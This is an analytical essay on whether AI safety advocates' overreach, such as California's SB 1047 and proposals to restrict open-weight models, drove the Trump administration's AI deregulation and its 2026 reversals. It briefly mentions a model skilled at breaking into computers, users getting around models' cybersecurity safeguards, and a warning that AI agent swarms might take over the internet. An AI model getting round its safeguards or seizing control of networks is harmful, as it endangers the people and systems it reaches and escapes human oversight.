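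Another of Chau's remarks better supports the second premise, that overreach created or organised opponents. He wrote that academics and industry had little reason to approach legislators before SB 1047, and that many were shocked to see lawmakers take it seriously. If so, the bill gave people who had not been politically active a reason to organise. But it did not create all of its opponents. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm ran one of the loudest campaigns against SB 1047, published a manifesto in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, that listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology.

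### The dispute over open weights

While the bill was still before the legislature, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered a more general explanation in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He called the AI safety movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that increased its power, whatever its members' motives. He cited its raising of large sums, its pursuit of influence over governments and companies, and its attempts to stop developers from releasing their models. He argued that outsiders cannot easily check motives, so they judge such a movement by the power it gains and push back. His examples of this backlash included an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

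In the comments, Ngo made a stronger claim about open models, whose weights (trained parameters) are public. He said safety advocates' hostility to open models had played a significant part in turning e/acc from a group of anonymous Twitter users into an organised political force, and was "perhaps the single biggest driver". He cited flags on which e/acc supporters dared the government to come and take their computer chips, and several libertarians he knew who had moved toward the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047.

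Another commenter thought a clash was extremely likely anyway, because passionate believers in rapid progress will fight any regulation of AI. Ngo answered that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone in other directions. He noted that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for years but had organised only recently. Ngo was asked for more evidence that safety advocates had caused the change, which the questioner considered the biggest point of dispute. He replied that "no legible evidence" came to mind. He was relying on his impressions as one of the few people with close social ties to both camps.

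That makes Ngo a useful source on how some accelerationists felt, but the views of a handful of acquaintances cannot establish the biggest cause of a political movement. A later reviewer of his post also doubted that advocates could have avoided the conflict, arguing that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent, so safety advocates would have faced a trade-off between attention and bipartisan support however politely they behaved.

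The accelerationists' fears had some basis in advocates' proposals. Besides the Center for AI Safety's suggested ban on open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, Weiss-Blatt cites a proposal by the International Center for Future Generations to prohibit the open release of advanced models trained with 10^25 or more. Gladstone AI, a firm working under a US government contract, suggested that releasing such models could justify prison sentences. These proposals fit the definition of overreach better than SB 1047 does. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force found "limited evidence" for restricting open models.

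SB 1047 contained no such ban, and its threshold was a thousand times higher than the one its co-sponsor had once suggested. But it created a problem for companies like Meta that release their models' weights. The bill required developers to consider before release whether other people could modify a model to cause critical harm, and a developer that misjudged this risk could not recall the weights. Someone who knew the Center for AI Safety's earlier proposal could reasonably read this requirement as a first step toward the ban. Advocates had moderated their demands, but opponents still understood the bill partly in light of the earlier ones.

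Ngo advised giving up some of these demands. He wrote that anyone who expected the main danger to come from large companies or governments should "basically ignore open-source", because a plan that tries to cover every possible threat provokes disproportionate resistance. He expected governments and the public to want to regulate the leading companies within a few years, unless a fight over open models had discredited the idea by then.

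Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, reached a similar view of the movement's goals in a May 2025 essay. She criticised two common aims of safety policy, keeping powerful models out of most people's hands (nonproliferation) and centralising control over AI development. She preferred approaches compatible with "dynamism", the writer Virginia Postrel's term for a society that learns through decentralised experiment. Toner shares the movement's worries about advanced AI, so her criticism is harder to dismiss than an accelerationist's. It explains why people who distrust concentrated power might oppose safety advocates on principle, though it does not show how many did.

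### Marked by the fight

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written in February 2025 after Vance's speech in Paris, the policy analyst Anton Leicht described a different harm. He argued that advocates had succeeded in 2023 because they were the first experts to brief politicians who knew they needed help, but that by 2025 politicians thought they understood AI and the experts had reputations. An aide could learn from one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and in a polarised capital that was enough to discredit many experts as neutral advisers.

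The fight over SB 1047 crossed party lines. Elon Musk, by then one of Trump's most important backers, endorsed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Having supported it therefore identified someone as a supporter of regulation more than as a Democrat. That support became a liability in Washington largely because the Trump administration associated AI regulation with Biden.

Leicht allows for this, attributing part of the movement's trouble to the swing against Democrats and technology regulation, both of which people associated with AI safety. He also blames weaknesses that had little to do with overreach. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities, and the movement had neglected the public, as JWS also complained. Democrats had not adopted the cause either, and few protested when Vance disowned it in Paris. Leicht argues that AI safety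 was tied closely enough to the Democrats to suffer from their losses but not to benefit from their wins. He warns advocates against preparing for another fight like SB 1047 in California, because any unpopular state law they supported would give their opponents more to use against them.

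## Trump's election, industry money, DeepSeek and China

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order two months before SB 1047 was introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would revoke the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". The Washington Times (2024) dates the rally to December 2023, just over a month after Biden signed the order, and reports that Trump repeated the pledge for nearly a year. The OpenAI board crisis had ended only that November, but Trump's complaint was about censorship, and he accused Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, of using AI to suppress political speech.

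The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its platform of 8 July 2024, promising to repeal an order that it called "dangerous" and said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". By then the California Senate had passed SB 1047 and the campaign against it had begun. The bill could therefore have influenced the platform's wording, but it could not have inspired the pledge, which Trump had made seven months earlier.

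### Deregulation in other fields

The AI pledge comes between promises to end a "crackdown" on cryptocurrency and to expand the space industry. Republicans also promised to cancel electric vehicle mandates, lift restrictions on oil, gas and coal, and bring back the deregulation of Trump's first term. On 31 January 2025 Trump told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they proposed. AI safety advocates had no part in the disputes over cars or coal. A president who wanted less regulation in nearly every industry would probably have wanted less in AI too, however carefully the advocates had behaved.

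Trump was not hostile to every safeguard on AI in his first term. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2019 he signed the first presidential order on AI, which told agencies to promote research and also to protect "civil liberties, privacy and American values". Shortly before leaving office he signed another, promoting "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, and Biden kept these policies. By late 2023, though, AI oversight had become the policy of Biden, the Democratic president Trump was trying to defeat.

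In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed Biden, arguing that acting alone through a 110-page order had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for a law. Scholars with EA funding had influenced the White House's thinking on AI, so advocates might share the blame if they had urged Biden to bypass Congress. Thierer did not accuse them of that, and most of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI and with technical standards.

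Some technology executives who welcomed the repeal could not explain what was wrong with the order. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, called it too long but would not name a harmful part. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his company strongly agreed with some of it.

### What DeepSeek can explain

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning system, on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, so R1 cannot have prompted the revocation. It probably didn't prompt the replacement order three days later either, because most of the alarm came the following week. On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

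Trump was already using competition with China as an argument when he announced Stargate, a private data centre project, on his second day in office. OPB (2025) reported that he said "China is a competitor and others are competitors".

DeepSeek may explain more of what happened in the following months. It made the Chinese threat look immediate two weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. It also weakened the case for restricting open American models, since a Chinese company was now giving away one nearly as good. In the AI Action Plan that July, the administration encouraged American companies to release open models and told CAISI to test Chinese ones for Communist Party talking points. Officials might have done both anyway, but DeepSeek gave them a strong reason. It would have hurt advocates of restricting open models even if those advocates had made no enemies.

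### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

If overreach changed federal policy, it most likely did so through investors who feared AI regulation, backed Trump and then gained influence over him. Marc Andreessen is the most likely example. He had supported Democrats for president from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, but in 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press.

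Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained their choice in a 90-minute podcast in July 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, lists three main grievances:

- **Taxes.** Biden's Treasury had proposed an annual 25 per cent tax on the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen said this would finish venture capital and called it "the final straw".
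- **AI.** Biden's order required government scrutiny of the most powerful systems. Andreessen thought this would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies.
- **Cryptocurrency.** Andreessen accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush an industry in which the firm had invested heavily.

Only the complaint about AI concerned something safety advocates had sought. The crypto complaint was connected to effective altruism through FTX, whose collapse, Hetzner points out, helped bring on the scrutiny Andreessen resented. Bankman-Fried may therefore have helped push crypto investors toward Trump.

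Andreessen said that at a White House meeting in the spring of 2024, officials told him the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. On the podcast he quoted them at length and called the quotation "verbatim", but in a *New York Times* interview in January 2025, which Mind Matters excerpts, he gave a shorter version in different words. The gist is the same, but both versions are one side's memory of a private conversation, and neither shows that advocates had asked for such a policy.

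Andreessen had also made up his mind about AI regulation much earlier. In June 2023 he published an essay arguing that AI would save the world and warning against regulating it. Fortune (2023) reports that he told an interviewer he wrote it in response to people whose fears he found "hysterical". So safety advocates did provoke him with their warnings, months before Biden's order. Whether those warnings were overreach depends on how good the evidence for them was, and Andreessen would probably have objected to milder ones too.

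Andreessen also had a financial interest in opposing AI rules. His firm had invested in AI start-ups including Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, and *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups. In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that technology leaders thought themselves special and were outraged when Biden tried to treat technology as an ordinary industry. Since Andreessen's interests and stated beliefs both predict opposition to AI rules, we can't tell from his endorsement which mattered more. The tax and crypto disputes better explain why Andreessen, a lifelong donor to Democrats, changed parties in 2024.

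Fear of safety rules explains Musk's support for Trump even less well. Musk was the technology industry's largest donor to Trump, spending more than $250 million to help elect him, many times Andreessen's contribution. During the same campaign, he endorsed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. His own complaint was about "woke AI" with liberal biases.

### Who wrote the policy

Andreessen and Horowitz had discussed the Republican pledge on AI with Trump over dinner. Andreessen said on the podcast that they had "confirmed all this" with him, according to a transcript in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. The word "confirmed" suggests they were checking a position Trump already held.

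Their influence grew after the election. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time helping Trump at Mar-a-Lago, according to Fortune. He also recruited staff for Musk's cost-cutting department. His colleague Scott Kupor left the firm to run the federal personnel office, and another partner, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, an investor and prominent accelerationist, became the president's AI and cryptocurrency czar. The third premise, that opponents of the safety movement shaped policy in 2025, is therefore mostly true.

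Dean Ball's account of the AI Action Plan shows how that influence worked. Trump gave the lead to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ball, then an adviser there, did most of the drafting. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, Ball said he "held the pen", which let him decide between agencies when their comments conflicted. By late April 2025 he had a draft about 75 per cent similar to the final version, and he spent the next two and a half months persuading agencies to accept it. He found a small number of the more than 10,000 public comments extremely useful, but he had done most of his research before he joined the White House.

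Ball had been one of SB 1047's leading critics, so the fight in California had some connection to the federal plan. But he was not hostile to AI safety. In November 2024 he had suggested that a Trump administration might take the subject more seriously than a Democratic one, and he told Statecraft that he still felt "great about that thesis". He thought Republicans would easily understand worries about human control over AI. His views may help explain why the plan kept federal testing for national security risks. Ball described the president's objective as "Achieve American AI dominance", and there is little sign that a quieter safety movement would have changed it.

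A dispute over state laws offers a rough test of the fourth premise, that policy would have been different without overreach. In the spring of 2026, Trump officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety and transparency bills, even though Republicans controlled both legislatures, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials may have already learned from earlier fights to distrust any safety bill. Sacks did speak of a "doomer industrial complex", so advocates' reputation affected at least the language he used. But he objected to state regulation in general, and more modest demands did not satisfy him.

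### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China began before the 2025 shift. Biden restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before he signed his AI order. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 Andreessen said he could have two very different conversations about AI with the same person in Washington, depending on whether China came up. When it didn't, he found officials eager to damage technology companies. He was describing a lobbying technique as well as a foreign policy concern, and a year later he used the same argument against Biden's order.

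Biden responded to competition with China by imposing export controls, and he continued to build safety institutions, so the competition did not make deregulation inevitable. Trump has been less consistent about export controls. In July 2025, the month he published a plan to win the AI race, he allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Ball defended the reasoning that such sales could keep China dependent on American hardware, but he wanted clear limits. Competition with China gave both presidents a reason to act. It helps explain why an argument for speed was persuasive in 2025, but it led to deregulation only under a president who already wanted fewer rules.

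### Did warnings make governments want AI more?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks advocates contributed to acceleration in a different way. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticizes them for announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as people at most tasks, was only a few years away. He argues that this gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to national survival. Marcus connects this with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted so aggressively "perhaps in part because of the hype".

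This would count as overreach if advocates claimed more than they could support, even if they offended no one. The idea is plausible. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He was boasting with nearly the same word that safety researchers had long used for what they feared most.

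But Marcus offers no evidence that any official wanted AI because of the warnings. Company executives made similar predictions, had more money to spread them and gained directly when people believed them. His argument also depends on the forecasts having been wildly wrong. That is harder to maintain now than when he drafted it in summer 2025 and listed AI's failures at chess and counting letters. By spring 2026, an Anthropic model was so good at finding ways to break into computers that the White House intervened to limit its distribution.

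### The reversals of 2026

That model, Mythos, is a useful test because it changed how dangerous AI seemed without changing the reputation of safety advocates. If hostility toward the advocates had been the main reason for the administration's policy, Mythos should have had little effect on it.

By early May 2026, officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden pursued it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Ball, whose plan had set the earlier course, wrote that the new one was "worse than the direction of AI policy under the Biden administration", as quoted in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). Mythos had changed policy more in a few weeks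 than advocates had in over a year. But advocates had helped create CAISI, which was now doing the testing, so their earlier work made the response easier.

The reversal did not last. On 21 May Trump postponed an order under which companies could voluntarily submit models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Some of the executives invited to the signing were already travelling to Washington. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the postponement to calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. Advocates had proposed licensing in the past, but Trump's own economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had floated a system like drug approval only a week before.

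The episode is strong evidence that a few wealthy men could change federal AI policy by telephone, but it does little to show that safety advocates had turned them into opponents. Musk had supported SB 1047, and both he and Zuckerberg were developing models that the government would have reviewed. Anthropic and OpenAI were on the other side, as were more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, who had signed a letter calling for mandatory testing. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an interested party, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

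Trump signed a weaker order in June that let companies decide whether to seek a review. That same month, he banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Officials had to rely on export control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. It seems Trump would act against a particular danger but resisted placing any ongoing obligation on the industry.

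In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He warned that within a year swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk indicated agreement. Trump called the idea "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He evidently preferred speed even when the heads of the country's leading AI companies asked him to slow down. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect his company from newer rivals, much as Vance had accused large firms in Paris. Trump also differed from other leaders, including China's. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position.

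Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and the leaders of Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories added that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws". The accord had no legal force, but Trump was now endorsing the kind of outside audit that opponents of SB 1047 had fought two years earlier.

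Trump refused a slowdown but accepted a modest request, which offers some encouragement to critics of overreach. But the request for a slowdown may have made the smaller one look reasonable. Trump also wanted to address public fears about AI when he met the executives, five weeks before midterm elections in which data centres had become an issue.

The argument within the government continued after the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October a new task force co-chaired by Kupor began 120 days of work on AI policy and told companies to report incidents. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes Sacks and the Pentagon official Emil Michael as wary of new rules, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Bessent came to the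 government from a hedge fund and Wiles from political campaigns, and both could worry about Mythos without admiring the AI safety movement.
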